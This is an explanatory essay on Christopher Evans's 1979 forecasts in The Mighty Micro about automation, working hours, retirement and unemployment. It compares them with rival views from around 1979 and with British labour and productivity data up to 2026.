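# Christopher Evans's predictions on automation, unemployment, leisure and the professions

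## Christopher Evans, The Mighty Micro and the argument from cheap computers

Christopher Evans (1931–1979) was a British psychologist and computer scientist who predicted that cheap computers would transform work, politics and everyday life by about 2000. He set out this forecast in his 1979 book *The Mighty Micro* and a television series of the same name that year. His predictions included a twenty-hour working week, retirement at fifty and a loss of influence for professions such as medicine and law. He called this change the Computer Revolution and expected it to come from the microprocessor, a computer's processing unit on a single small silicon chip, also called the micro, the chip or the microchip at the time. The wider field of microelectronics is the making and use of electronic circuits small enough to fit on a chip.

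Evans grew up in Wales, served two years in the Royal Air Force, worked as a science journalist and graduated in psychology from University College London in 1960. His doctoral research at the University of Reading was on eye movements and pattern perception. In 1964 he joined the computer science division of the National Physical Laboratory, a government research centre at Teddington, near London, and worked there until he died of cancer on 10 October 1979. He knew and interviewed many of the people who had built the first computers. SIGCIS's *History of Computing in the UK*, a guide for historians, lists the interviews, which the Science Museum issued on twenty cassettes in 1976. His career did not include economics, though many of his best-known forecasts are about working hours, jobs and how a society shares out its work.

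### The book, its revisions and the television series

The London publisher Victor Gollancz released Evans's *The Mighty Micro* in 1979 as a 255-page hardback priced at £5.50. An American edition followed in 1980 as *The Micro Millennium*. Gizmodo's *The Micro Millennium (1979)* reprints the back cover of the American paperback, on which the publisher promised readers dolls that respond to speech, lawn-mowing robots and a pocket-size diagnostic aid for doctors. The book itself was more sober, and a good part of it is a history of the computer.

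*The Mighty Micro* needed a new edition within a year of its completion because the technology had moved so far, according to Hillary (1981) in *In love with a computer*, a review for the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*. Evans died before completing the revision, and Robin Webster finished it. Open Library, an online catalogue, dates the revised Coronet paperback to November 1980 and a further Gollancz edition to 1982. Quotations from the revised paperback may therefore come from Webster's updates. Hillary thought events were already overtaking the new version too, but did not count this against Evans, since some of the forecasts were coming true.

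Evans wrote and presented a six-part television series based on the book, which ATV made and the ITV network showed between October and December 1979. He was ill with cancer during filming and, according to the blog post *The Mighty Micro* (2017), died three weeks before the first programme was shown. D'Addario (2013), in *Who Wants All These Cheap Computers Anyway*, recounts that the series was unfinished when Evans died, so the last part, "All Our Tomorrows", relied on the producer, Lawrence Moore, and his guests, I. J. Good, James Martin, Barrie Sherman and Tom Stonier. The fourth part, "The Introverted Society", included a prototype that D'Addario recognised as a forerunner of the Kindle.

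### Britain and the chip in 1979

Few of the people Evans addressed had ever used a computer. The historian James Sumner (2012) notes in *'Today, Computers Should Interest Everybody'* that in the late 1970s only trained professionals and a few devoted enthusiasts used the machines directly. A hobbyist could buy a kit such as the MK14 for £39.95 and solder it together. Ready-made American machines still cost between £350 and £700 in 1980, when the British entrepreneur Clive Sinclair launched his ZX80 at £99.95. Even in 1984, only 9 per cent of British homes had a computer, by the best estimate Sumner could find.

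The chip had suddenly become a public worry. In 1978 the BBC broadcast *Now the Chips Are Down*, a documentary about what cheap computing power might do to the economy and employment, and cabinet ministers and senior civil servants watched it at a special screening. The Prime Minister, James Callaghan, called 1978 the year Britain "woke up to microelectronics". The country was already in economic trouble, with high inflation and unemployment and its old industries shrinking. Widespread strikes marked the winter of 1978–79, just before Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives took office.

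Sumner links the demand for books about the chip to this mood. Britons knew that their country had long been in relative decline, and the microprocessor looked as if it might either complete that decline or reverse it. He calls *The Mighty Micro* the key example of the genre. Evans offered his readers both prospects. He wrote that job opportunities would be "prodigal" for people who informed themselves about the new technology, while those who would not learn would find the world "an alarmingly alien place".

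### Why the price mattered more than the power

Many others shared Evans's view that the interesting thing about the chip was its price. In *Management Services and the Microprocessor*, a September 1979 report for computer managers, Goldblum (1979) called the microprocessor the most topical subject in computing and argued that economics, more than technology, had set the pace of integrated circuit development.

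A microprocessor of 1979 was feeble beside the large computers in banks and laboratories, but each extra copy cost very little to make. Engineers laid out the circuit once, with the help of a computer, and transferred the drawing to photographic plates. Manufacturers could then print the same pattern in silicon over and over, which spread the large cost of design over an enormous number of chips. Because a microprocessor follows whatever program its owner stores in it, one design could serve in a till, a toy and a cooker. Large sales lowered the price, and the lower price made new uses practical, which increased sales further.

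Writers of the time used comparisons to convey how far computers had shrunk and fallen in price. *The micro revolution*, a 1982 article, described a roomful of valves and wires shrinking to the size of a cornflake in three decades. For cost, the favourite comparison was with the motor car. James Cortada, of the IBM Institute for Business Value, traced an early version to the June 1978 issue of *Fortune*, in which a computing executive calculated that if cars had made equal progress over thirty years, a Rolls-Royce would sell for $2.50 and travel two million miles on a gallon. One of Evans's own comparisons concerned storage. According to the Centre for Computing History's *The Mighty Micro (1st Edition)*, a museum record of the hardback, he expected an entire library to fit into the space of a single book by 2001.

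Cheap computers can be used where nobody would have paid for computing before. Washing machines and cookers, for example, already had pre-set controls, but these were bulkier and more expensive than the microelectronic ones replacing them. Each such use matters little by itself, but Evans based his case on their combined effect and on the fact that a firm needed little money or time to add another.

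Evans compared the microprocessor to the steam engine. According to Jack Shafer's review of the American edition in Reason, *From Talking Toys to Talking Tools*, the Industrial Revolution came about because the steam engine was a portable and economical source of mechanical power, which "emancipated and amplified muscle power". The microprocessor was a portable and very cheap source of computation, and Evans predicted that it would do the same for the power of the brain. The analogy works well because people had water wheels and horses before steam, just as they had computers before chips. In both cases, the new technology made power cheap and portable enough for an ordinary business to install it wherever there was work to do.

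Competition would then force firms to adopt microprocessors. Makers of mechanical watches and calculators had already lost their markets to electronics within about ten years, and Shafer concluded from Evans that every established industry would likewise have to use microprocessors or fold. Trade unions and firms short of capital might ask governments for protection, but foreign rivals would have gone ahead with the technology. Shafer also hoped that the chip would shrink the state, though this may owe more to *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, than to the book. In the television series, Evans extended the argument to whole countries, saying in a passage that D'Addario quotes that those that held back would become "steadily less competitive", like the countries that had missed the Industrial Revolution.

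The argument is strong up to this point, and most of it concerns things that had already begun to happen by 1979. Evans's forecast of the speed of change is weaker. He reckoned that the Industrial Revolution had taken 150 years and thought the Computer Revolution might run its course in twenty-five, ending in about 2004. He reasoned that computer technology was entering a period of exponential growth, and that social and economic change would "probably" follow "at the same conceptually unmanageable pace". The forecast depends heavily on that second claim. The price of the chip can explain why computers would spread, but it is much weaker evidence of how soon people would rearrange their lives around them. A cheaper chip doesn't make it easier to retrain a workforce, change a law or persuade a patient to trust a machine, and these may well be what holds a society back.

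The argument also does not cover all the tasks in the forecasts. In Reason, Shafer says that the microprocessor can take over any task that "can be exactly defined and requires no human judgment". Controlling an oven or adding up a bill fits that description, but teaching a child or advising a client does not obviously fit it, at least with the programs of 1979. For those tasks, Evans needed the further premise that machines would soon become much more intelligent, which falling silicon prices could not establish by themselves.

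### The forecasts for the year 2000

The book gives a rough timetable. Evans expected governments and corporations to rely more and more on computer modelling between 1979 and 1982. He expected the full force of the revolution to arrive in the "turbulent 1980's", with powerful teaching computers appearing in the middle or later years of the decade. During the 1990s, computers would increasingly serve as "intellectual and emotional partners".

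For the year 2000 itself, the blog post *The Mighty Micro* lists four predictions that he is said to have made in 1978:

1. The printed word would be virtually obsolete.
2. Computer-based education, in which a program presents the material, sets questions and responds to each pupil, would have begun to supplant schools and teachers.
3. Money in the form of coins and notes would almost have vanished.
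4. Artificial intelligence would have made substantial and dramatic advances.

The blogger does not name the publication where the four predictions first appeared, and is the only source for the 1978 date. The predictions are consistent with other people's accounts of the book and the series. D'Addario, for instance, reports that the television programmes predicted the end of paper money. They also suggested that theft would end with it, which he thought naive.

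Evans's social forecasts went further. He predicted that everyone would work twenty hours a week and retire at fifty, and that the professions would lose influence. Citizens would take a direct part in politics through regular electronic referendums. Cities would empty and people would travel less because they would work from home. Evans thought that computer games, home tuition and a certain amount of "social turbulence" outside would help to keep them there. Communism would fall as people in poorer societies saw how deprived they were compared with others. War would lose its attraction once governments had learned from computer models that they could not win.

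Evans also predicted a long list of devices. Some were domestic, such as robotic lawn mowers, doors that open only to their owner's voice and a wristwatch that monitors the heart and blood pressure. Others were much more ambitious, including self-driving cars that avoid collisions and, eventually, ultra-intelligent machines with far greater powers than humans.

Evans had few doubts about the direction of change, and wrote that the revolution would be "unstoppable" once under way. According to the blog post *The Mighty Micro*, he was unsure only of the pace: the changes might come sooner than 2000, or take a decade or so longer. Hillary took a somewhat different message from the revised edition, chiefly that readers should expect rapid developments, "some of them in directions that cannot be foreseen". The two reports are compatible if Evans was certain that cheap computers would change nearly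 everything but less certain which inventions would do it. His allowance on timing is more useful for checking his predictions, because it sets a limit of about 2010, a decade after his original date.

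## Four views from around 1979 on what the microchip would do to jobs

Nearly everyone who wrote about the microprocessor around 1979 agreed that it would destroy jobs, but they disagreed about whether enough new ones would replace them. If not, the result would be technological unemployment, a net loss of jobs to machines. Evans expected a great deal of work to disappear, but he was cheerful about it because he thought people could take the gain as free time.

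### Evans and the twenty-hour week

The twenty-hour week and retirement at fifty come from the Centre for Computing History's summary of the book. The Liberal peer Lord Avebury gave a slightly different version in a talk at the University of Sussex on 1 November 1979, which Personal Computer World (1980) printed in shortened form. He described a week of 16 to 20 hours by the end of the century, "diminishing thereafter to zero". Avebury did not attribute these figures to Evans, but gave them straight after his account of Evans's forecasts.

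The case for shorter hours follows from Evans's argument about competition. If every firm has to automate or fail, output per hour will rise whether or not anyone welcomes the machines. Society can then have more goods, or the same goods for less work. Choosing less work had a precedent. *A dream of ease* (Granter, 2008), a history of such forecasts, cites the historian Benjamin Hunnicutt's account of how American workers won shorter hours in the late nineteenth century and the first two decades of the twentieth.

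But Evans was bolder than his best-known predecessors. In the early 1930s the economist John Maynard Keynes imagined a fifteen-hour week about a century away. In 1967 the American futurologist Herman Kahn expected annual working hours to fall only from 2,000 to between 1,700 and 1,900 by 2000. Evans's twenty-hour week comes to fewer than 1,000 hours a year after holidays.

By rough arithmetic, the microprocessor would have had to triple output per hour between 1979 and 2000 for Evans's predictions to come true without making the country poorer. Halving a forty-hour week would require output per hour to double, which means growth of about 3.4 per cent a year. Retiring at fifty instead of sixty-five would also cut a working life that began at twenty from forty-five years to thirty. Together, the two changes would reduce lifetime working hours to a third of their former level and raise the required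 growth to about 5.4 per cent a year. People would then have far more leisure but no more goods than in 1979.

Evans expected a difficult transition. Avebury understood him to mean that jobs would vanish "at an ever increasing rate" from 1979 onwards, and that highly skilled jobs would go as well as dull ones. D'Addario noted that robots in the television series end drudgery but cause unease about employment. Hillary listed early retirement among the "perplexing matters" in the book. Evans still expected plenty of work for people who learned about the technology. None of these writers reports an estimate from Evans of how many people would be out of work, or for how long.

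He also seems to have proposed very little policy. The historian Christopher Olewicz, in *The Lost Hope of ‘The Mighty Micro’*, reports that Evans feared Britain would fall behind unless it acted at once to educate the public about computers. Neither Olewicz nor the reviewers mention any plan of his for paying people a full wage for half the hours, or for supporting them from the age of fifty. His own work may explain some of his confidence. Malcolm Peltu's tribute to him in Personal Computer World describes his team's projects at the National Physical Laboratory, including Mavis, which gave disabled people new ways to use a computer. Evans had seen cheap computing help individuals, and he expected it to help society in much the same way.

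### The case for mass unemployment

Iann Barron, a founder of the state-backed chip maker Inmos, and Ray Curnow, of the Science Policy Research Unit, made one of the gloomiest forecasts. In a report for the government, they expected unemployment of 10 to 15 per cent of the workforce, roughly the peak rate of the 1930s depression. Harman, in *Is a Machine After Your Job?*, a socialist pamphlet on the new technology, took the figure from the *Financial Times* of 13 November 1978, when the report was still secret.

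The white-collar union ASTMS went further. Its research department predicted five million unemployed by the mid-1990s, even if the government did everything possible to expand the economy. Avebury quoted another of the union's forecasts, that as many as 3.9 million "information workers", from secretaries to managers, would lose their jobs by 1991. Some of them would presumably find other jobs, so the second figure is not a forecast of unemployment.

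Harman made the fullest case that new jobs would not make up for those lost. He looked at where replacement jobs might come from, beginning with the chip factories. Inmos had £50 million of public money and planned to employ 4,000 people in Britain and 1,000 in the United States. The American manufacturer Texas Instruments thought that 1,000 people could eventually make the world's supply of the basic memory chip. Software offered more jobs, but the BBC's *Now the Chips Are Down* had estimated that a fully computerised Britain would have only 60,000 software engineers. Barron and Curnow gave a reason to expect such small numbers. They thought information technology would directly influence 95 per cent of the economy, while supporting the industry itself would affect between 1 and 5 per cent.

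That left services and new products as possible sources of jobs. Services had absorbed displaced workers before, but Harman now expected the chip to destroy jobs fastest there, with a word processor displacing two typists out of three. He quoted the economist George Ray, who thought services could lose 1.25 million jobs in twelve years. New products would create work only if people could afford to buy them. Governments were holding down wages, British investment was lower than five years earlier, and British employers did not expect world trade to grow fast enough to help. Even in electronics, where output was growing by at least 15 per cent a year, an official working party expected employment to stay between 125,000 and 128,000.

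The government's own Think Tank argued in its report that forecasts of three to five million unemployed underestimated the new markets that microelectronics would create. Carolyn Hayman, one of its economists, thought that services could keep absorbing people. Harman granted that clerks whose skills the typewriter made obsolete had usually found other work, but he pointed out that the power loom had ruined 200,000 hand-loom weavers.

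Harman argues convincingly that the chip factories could not employ everyone their products displaced. He is less convincing about services, because he could count the typists at risk but could not estimate how many new kinds of jobs would appear. His argument about demand is the best of the four, though much of it has little to do with microchips. He cites an estimate that Britain would need five years of 5 per cent growth to restore full employment, even without job losses from the new technology.

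### Sherman and the last programme

Barrie Sherman, a trade unionist and author, feared the same outcome but thought the country could avoid it. He was one of the four guests who replaced Evans in the last television programme, and the opinions in it are theirs, not his. Olewicz quotes them at length.

Sherman saw two ways forward. Britain could adopt the technology without changing its institutions, which he predicted would lead to mass unemployment, misery and a society run "at bayonet point". Or it could negotiate, cut the amount of work and share out the proceeds. He thought that people should count trips to work instead of hours, and he looked forward to two-day weeks and five-day weekends. One obstacle he saw, which no wage settlement would remove, was that people in Britain describe themselves by their jobs, as joiners or milkmen, and tend to lose their sense of who they are when they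 lose the job.

His fellow guests had different outlooks. I. J. Good, who had worked on codebreaking at Bletchley Park, thought that average working time might fall to an hour a week. He called this pleasant but dangerous, since nobody knew whether people would use the time wisely or whether humans were "dispensable". Tom Stonier, an academic, expected that within thirty years no more than a tenth of the labour force would produce material goods. The rest would work in services, mostly in jobs that "relate people to people", such as education and health care, which is close to what Harman ruled out. James Martin, a computer pioneer and businessman, expected new kinds of job and an end to commuting, because office workers could do everything from their own village over a fast link. He also said that "in a sense nobody is in control".

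Sherman wanted a form of work-sharing, which means spreading the available work over more people by cutting each person's hours or working years. The Trades Union Congress (TUC) already had a more modest package of this kind, built around a 35-hour week, less overtime, longer holidays and early retirement on better pensions. Avebury examined the package in his Sussex talk. He thought it would work if it did not raise labour costs per unit of output, but unions naturally expected to keep their basic pay. British goods would then cost more, and the jobs would go to Europe, America and Japan. He concluded that the best the country could hope for was a trade-off between sharing work and containing inflation.

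### A "non-problem" and a "paper wolf"

Philip Virgo, who chaired the Conservative Computer Forum, thought all of this started from the wrong question. In a pamphlet that the Conservative Political Centre published in May 1979, he called the threat to jobs a "non-problem" beside Britain's other troubles. Employers already could not find enough workers while unemployment rose, which suggested to him that the country was short of the right skills, not of work. He argued that automation had so far always created more jobs than it destroyed, and that within twenty years a falling birth rate would start to shrink the labour force anyway. The complete text of the pamphlet is available as Computer Weekly's *Cashing in on the Chips*.

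He thought 40 per cent of clerical and administrative staff in private services were at risk, and up to two-thirds of those in the public sector. But he believed computers could only do tasks whose rules someone could write down, so nurses and street cleaners were safe. The savings in clerical work could pay for more nurses and street cleaners, and for shops, banks and public offices to open in the evenings and at weekends.

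Virgo thought the difficulty was moving people from old jobs to new ones. About 400,000 people changed jobs each month, but mostly from one bank or building site to another. He wanted to retrain between three and five million workers in completely new skills within a decade. Workers who moved lost pension rights, and council tenants could not easily find another home. He therefore thought that a trade unionist who did everything he could to keep an obsolete job was behaving quite rationally. His remedies included transferable pensions, higher redundancy and unemployment pay, and far more retraining. He dismissed job sharing as "a nonsense" because people with a shorter week would work overtime, take a second job or do their own repairs, which would put local craftsmen out of work.

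"Non-problem" is a misleading summary of Virgo's view. He also warned that if firms used the chip only to provide the same service more cheaply, Britain would face unemployment on a scale unseen since the 1880s. His confidence depended on employers choosing to improve what they sold, and on a retraining effort larger than any the country had attempted.

Rory Johnston, the public affairs editor of *Computer Weekly*, blamed the press for the alarm. *Who's Afraid Of The Micro Chip?* (Johnston, 1981) is a reprint, for computer hobbyists, of an article he published in the *Sunday Times* in June 1980. Its subtitle describes the chip as "only a paper wolf". He complained that journalists had convinced the public that computers could do far more than they could, and that most people would inevitably lose their jobs. Window-washing machines, for example, were in his view well beyond the engineering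 of the near future.

Johnston mainly disputed claims about how many workers a chip could replace. In the passage that INMC 80 News (1981) reprints, ASTMS had declared that one chip could replace 800 white-collar workers. Johnston answered that an office machine with a chip in it raised one worker's output by about 100 per cent, on a very rough average, so that "for 'hundreds' read 'one'". This rebuts the ASTMS claim, but it is less reassuring than Johnston seems to have thought. If each clerk can do twice the work and the amount of work stays the same, an office needs half as many clerks. Avebury quoted a higher estimate for typing from the computer firm Logica, that one word processor could do the work of three and a half to five typewriters. Under either estimate, many jobs could be lost, or none if cheaper office work leads people to want much more of it.

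### Calhoun's reply to inevitability

In *The Microcomputer Revolution?*, the American sociologist Craig Calhoun (1981) objected to popular books that treated the technology as something that "just happens". He argued that people choose among possible technologies, that somebody has to pay for them, and that society decides who gains and who suffers. This contradicts the idea of an "unstoppable" revolution, but he did not name Evans in this criticism, and he used *The Micro Millennium* as a source for several facts.

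He had evidence from the industry. Chip makers could already produce memory chips four times as large as the standard ones, but sold only limited quantities because more of them came out faulty and nobody was sure of a mass market. In Japan, the government and five companies had pooled $400 million for research between 1976 and 1980, so Japan's advance was partly the result of a political decision. Offices did not always buy what saved money, either. Calhoun thought executives clung to their secretaries because a secretary showed how important the boss was and did some of the work the boss took credit for.

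Evans has a fair answer to much of this. One executive may keep a secretary for show, but a rival who doesn't will have lower costs and, sooner or later, an advantage in the market. Most of Calhoun's examples involve delays and changes of direction, and cheap computing could still spread to nearly every business despite them.

Calhoun is much more convincing than Evans on working hours. Suppose two firms each employ 100 clerks for forty hours a week, and new machines double what a clerk can do in an hour. One firm follows Evans and keeps all 100 clerks on full pay for a twenty-hour week. Its output and wage bill stay the same. The other keeps fifty clerks on forty hours, so it produces just as much for half the wages and can undercut the first. This is Avebury's objection to the TUC plan on a smaller scale. The competition that was supposed to make automation inevitable therefore works against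 the twenty-hour week, unless a law or union agreement binds both firms, and foreign competitors make even that difficult.

Calhoun likewise concluded that whether computers shortened the working week or raised unemployment would depend "largely on governments and/or concerted trade union activity". He thought most Western governments had been willing to accept fairly high unemployment and soften its effects, with the Scandinavian countries and Austria as the main exceptions. In his view, workers elsewhere had good reason to resist labour-saving machines until they had a full-employment policy, which society could presumably afford if the boldest claims for microelectronics were true.

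### What British governments did

The British state funded chip production and efforts to get firms to use chips. James Callaghan's Labour government committed £100 million to chip technology, which Virgo dismissed as "far too little, applied wrongly". The National Enterprise Board, a state investment body, spent £50 million setting up Inmos. Calhoun noted that Thatcher's Conservatives also favoured Inmos. By comparison, Harman put Japanese spending on microprocessor production at £500 million.

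Olewicz says that the concerns Evans raised led to questions in Parliament about the challenge of the new technology. In November 1979 Avebury, who sat in the House of Lords, acknowledged substantial official help for firms that used microelectronics and for training their staff, but saw no sign that the government felt any need to explain the changes to consumers or trade unionists. France was planning film festivals, programming contests and open days at government computer centres. West Germany had a £250 million programme for 1980 to 1983, partly to encourage an exchange of ideas between the industry and the public.

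Evans's single proposal overlapped with the sceptics' proposals only on education. Virgo had asked for £100 million to put at least one British-built microcomputer in every secondary school within three years. Computer Weekly gives his pamphlet some of the credit for the Micros in Schools Programme, which was to provide a computer in every secondary school by 1982.

Olewicz similarly claims that Evans's television series led to the BBC Computer Literacy Project, for which the Cambridge firm Acorn built the BBC Micro. He cites no BBC document or member of staff in support, and the BBC had its own reasons to be interested, having broadcast *Now the Chips Are Down* a year before Evans's series. The series may well have added to public demand for such a project, but the claim that it caused the project remains unproven.

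### Where the four views part

The first disagreement is over whether new jobs would replace old ones. Harman and ASTMS thought they would not, at least without a very different economic policy, while Virgo thought they would if workers could move and retrain. Evans's forecast depends on many of the old jobs not being replaced. If every displaced clerk found new full-time work, as Virgo hoped, Britain would avoid mass unemployment, but nobody would have a twenty-hour week. Calhoun treated the number of jobs as an open question that policy could affect.

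They also disagreed about who would or should receive the gain. Evans expected everyone to receive it as free time. Virgo wanted much of it to go to customers, as better service at more convenient hours, and he expected people still to be working for a living in 1990. Harman thought the owners of industry would keep it until workers took control of the technology. Avebury feared a small, "information-rich" elite with interesting jobs and a mass of people with dull work or none. Sherman wanted Evans's shorter week but thought people would have to negotiate for it.

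## What happened to working hours, retirement and unemployment

The working week in Britain has become shorter since 1979, but by much less than Evans expected. The average was 32.4 hours, and the most common week 40, according to *The times they arent a changin* (2020), a study by the Resolution Foundation think tank. It found that hours fell between 1979 and 2009 and then stopped falling. If they had kept falling at the same rate, the average week would have been an hour shorter by 2020. That implies that hours fell by about an hour a decade, from an average of 35 or 36 in 1979.

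Britain's average working week has not exceeded 33.5 hours since 1992, when the official figures republished in Trading Economics' *Average Weekly Hours* begin. It was 31.8 hours in January 2026. The lowest average was 26.1 hours in June 2020, so even during the national lockdown people worked six hours a week more than Evans forecast. His forecast comes to fewer than 1,000 hours a year, but the lowest British average since 1970 was 1,364, also in 2020, according to the online compilation *Hours worked*.

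These averages include part-timers, so they can fall even if full-time workers' hours do not. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) reports that men in Britain worked a total of 628 million hours a week in early 1971 and 622 million around the end of 2019. Population growth roughly offset a lower employment rate and more part-time work among men. Women's total hours rose over the same period because the population grew and more women took jobs.

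Hours may have kept falling after 2009. In 2026 the ONS changed how it estimates them, and the Resolution Foundation's *Revision of labour* (2026) calculates from the new figures that the average week shortened by about 5 per cent between 2007 and 2024. The old figures showed a 1 per cent rise. Financial News' *UK output per hour rises 2.5% in third quarter* (2026) reports that by the third quarter of 2026 average hours were 12.1 per cent below their 1997 level. This is a real gain in free time, but far less than a halving of working hours.

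Evans's prediction about retirement was even less accurate, and policy moved in the opposite direction. In 1979 men could draw the state pension at 65 and women at 60. Both now wait until at least 66, and the age began rising towards 67 in 2026. Some people do stop work at fifty, but they are clearly a minority. The House of Commons Library counts 20.8 per cent of people aged 16 to 64 as economically inactive, meaning they neither have a job nor are looking for one. The ages 50 to 64 cover fifteen of the forty-nine years in that range. If everyone in those fifteen years had retired, the rate would be about 30 per cent even if everyone under fifty had a job.

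### The unemployment of the 1980s

Mass unemployment did arrive, and quickly. An average of 1,075,800 people were out of work in 1979, or 4.0 per cent of the workforce, according to the Employment Gazette's *Historical Supplement No. 1* (1989). By June 1986 the number was 3.13 million, according to figures a minister gave Parliament (Hansard, 1989). International figures in FRED's *Infra-Annual Labor Statistics*, which use a different measure, show peaks of 11.2 per cent in 1986 and 10.4 per cent in 1993.

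Barron and Curnow's forecast of 10 to 15 per cent unemployment looked very accurate for several years. ASTMS forecast five million unemployed by the mid-1990s, but the 1993 peak was roughly three million. By 2000 the unemployment rate was back between 5 and 6 per cent.

The timing makes it hard to blame the microchip for much of this. Unemployment rose by 26.9 per cent in 1980 and 59.2 per cent in 1981, according to another answer in Hansard (1989). The increases then became smaller every year, and unemployment fell from 1987. Few offices had microcomputers in 1981, and many more bought them in the second half of the decade, when unemployment was coming down. If chips had been the main cause, the largest increases should have come later.

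Recession and government policy fit the timing of the rise in unemployment much better than automation does. Thatcher's government kept interest rates high to bring down inflation, and a strong pound made British exports expensive just as demand was falling. Many of the factories that closed were in old industries that were already shrinking.

A recession can also explain why unemployment stayed high for years after output had recovered. The Economics Observatory estimates that between 1974 and 2019 each percentage point by which growth fell below its trend in a recession added 0.45 points to the unemployment rate, while each point above the trend in a recovery took off only 0.27. The economy needed about 1.7 points of extra growth to reverse the rise in unemployment caused by one lost point. Microelectronics may also have contributed, since a firm that had bought new machines may not have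 needed to rehire everyone when orders returned. National totals don't show how many typists lost their jobs to word processors and how many lost them because their employers went bankrupt, but the effect of microelectronics was probably small beside that of the recession.

Employment grew in the long run. It fell from 25.2 million in 1979 to 24.3 million in 1984, then reached 27.5 million in 2000, according to the UK Housing Review's *Measures of employment and unemployment in the UK*. The House of Commons Library gives 34.62 million for July to September 2026, with unemployment at 4.6 per cent. Virgo was right that new work would appear, though not all of it was secure. About 1.4 million of the 2.3 million people added between 1979 and 2000 were self-employed.

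### What the shorter week would have cost

To meet Evans's forecasts and still produce what it did in 1979, Britain would have needed 2.88 times as much output per hour. This assumes that the population and the share of people with jobs stay the same, that there are equal numbers of people at each age, and that people start work at 16 (the earlier estimate of 5.4 per cent growth a year assumed 20). Retiring at 50 instead of 65 then cuts a working life from 49 years to 34, which requires output per hour to rise by a factor of 49/34, or 1.44. Halving the week as well doubles that to 2.88.

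| Change by 2000, with 1979 output | Output per hour needed (1979 = 100) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Retirement at 50, forty-hour week | 144 | 1.8% |
| Twenty-hour week, retirement at 65 | 200 | 3.4% |
| Both | 288 | 5.2% |
| What Britain achieved, roughly | 152 | 2% |

The last row relies on *Labour productivity*, an unsigned page on the statistics website UK Pulse, which puts average productivity growth before 2008 at around 2 per cent a year. The rate for 1979 to 2000 may have been somewhat different, but the figure would have to be far too low for Evans's forecast to hold. Cheap microprocessors did not raise output per hour nearly as much as his forecast required.

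Even with growth of only 2 per cent a year, Britain could by 2000 have produced its 1979 output with everyone working about twenty-six hours a week, or with everyone working thirty-eight hours a week and retiring at fifty, but it did neither.

Growth then slowed. The Resolution Foundation calculates from the new official figures that output per hour rose by 1.0 per cent a year between 2007 and 2019, twice the rate in the old figures. Financial News reports that it had risen a further 8.8 per cent by the third quarter of 2026. Over the three periods combined, output per hour rose to about 2.1 times its 1979 level. By this rough estimate, Britain became productive enough for the twenty-hour week at 1979 living standards in the early 2020s, about twenty years late. At the recent pace, it would take about another quarter of a century to become productive enough for retirement at fifty as well.

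People took most of the gain in output per hour as goods and services. If the average week has shortened from about 35.5 hours to 31.8 while output per hour has roughly doubled, only about a seventh of the gain went into shorter hours. Evans expected output per hour to grow much faster than it did, and he wrongly expected people to take the gain as free time.

### Why the gains did not become leisure

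Keynes made only the second mistake. In his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, he forecast a fifteen-hour week, on the condition that there was no population growth and no major war. Skidelsky (2024), in *Presentation for the Miami Book Fair*, compares this forecast with what happened in rich countries. Average real income per head rose about fivefold, from $5,000 to $25,000 in 1990 prices, much as Keynes had expected, but the full-time week fell only from about 50 hours to 40. Neither condition held, but Skidelsky, Keynes's biographer, thinks Keynes also overlooked other things.

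One explanation was that people go on wanting more. A British worker could in principle live at the 1979 standard on far fewer hours, but almost everyone compares themselves with their neighbours rather than with a household of 1979, and advertisers encourage them to. Granter recounts Hunnicutt's argument that American business leaders of the 1920s feared contented workers would choose free time over shopping, and promoted a "gospel of consumption" to prevent it. The American writer Sebastian De Grazia had noticed by 1962 that every half century since the Industrial Revolution, "men of wisdom and vision" had wrongly predicted more free time.

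The split between hours and output fits this explanation, but it is weak evidence of what people want, because someone whose employer offers forty hours or nothing has not chosen income over leisure. The revised hours figures also fit poorly with the simplest version of the explanation, in which people take more leisure as they grow richer. If that were right, hours should have fallen slowest when pay stagnated after 2007, but they kept falling.

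Competition for scarce goods would keep people working even if they no longer wanted more consumer goods. The supply of houses within walking distance of a good school is fixed, unlike the supply of televisions. A couple that halves its working hours can no longer outbid couples that don't. If every couple did so at once, they could all bid less and the same people might end up in the same houses. House prices in Britain have risen much faster than earnings since the late 1990s, as one would expect if this explanation were right, though low interest rates and a shortage of building would also have raised them. Such competition is a good explanation of why an individual can't simply choose the working week Evans predicted, but a weaker one for the period before 2000, when most of the missing leisure should have appeared.

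New work also took up the time that machines saved. Employment growth is evidence of this, because a fixed amount of work would have required fewer workers as output per hour rose. De Grazia saw something similar in the home, where cars and labour-saving appliances seemed to leave people more harried than before. Employment figures count the new jobs but don't measure whether the new tasks were worth more to anyone than the time off would have been.

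Skidelsky's last explanation is that Keynes assumed everyone would share the gains. Some people have cut their hours because they can afford to, while others work longer than they want in order to keep what they have. Recent British figures partly support him. In the third quarter of 2026 output per hour was 2.5 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to the ONS's *Labour productivity, UK*, while the House of Commons Library puts the rise in real average pay, excluding bonuses, at 0.4 per cent. A single year is weak evidence, and the two figures adjust for inflation differently. The longer stagnation in British wages also dates mainly from the financial crisis, which is too late to explain why a twenty-hour week was not standard in 2000.

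Skidelsky adds, as Sherman did in Evans's last programme, that people value jobs as a source of identity and resist losing them even with compensation. That may explain some reluctance to retire at fifty, but it explains much less about working hours, since a joiner can work three days a week and keep that identity.

Trials of a four-day week address only part of this problem. They typically cut the week to about thirty-two hours on full pay, and employers who volunteer probably already believe the work will fit. A good result would mean such firms can remove a day of meetings and wasted time without losing output. It would provide little evidence about a twenty-hour week, or about whether a firm could keep its shorter hours while competing with one that used the same improvements to cut staff.

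### Artificial intelligence and jobs in 2026

Fears about AI have revived the argument of 1979, but British employment totals show no clear sign yet of large job losses. Three official measures set out by the House of Commons Library differ on whether employment is rising. A household survey shows 427,000 more people in work over the year to July–September 2026, payroll records show 90,000 fewer employees over the same period, and a count of jobs shows an increase of 61,000 in the year to June. Only a very large effect of AI on total employment would stand out from differences of this size.

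Hiring is weak, particularly for the young. Vigar (2026), in *Labour Market Briefing*, reports that around a million young people are not in education, employment or training, and that retail and hospitality have lost 140,000 jobs in a year. AI could be contributing, but there are more ordinary causes. Small firms told the ONS that they may not be recruiting because labour costs have risen (*Labour market overview, UK*, 2026). The recent growth in output per hour is not good evidence that AI is already transforming work, either. The Productivity Institute's *The boom in the denominator* warns that the measure can improve simply because labour input has stopped growing, even if firms are no more capable than before.

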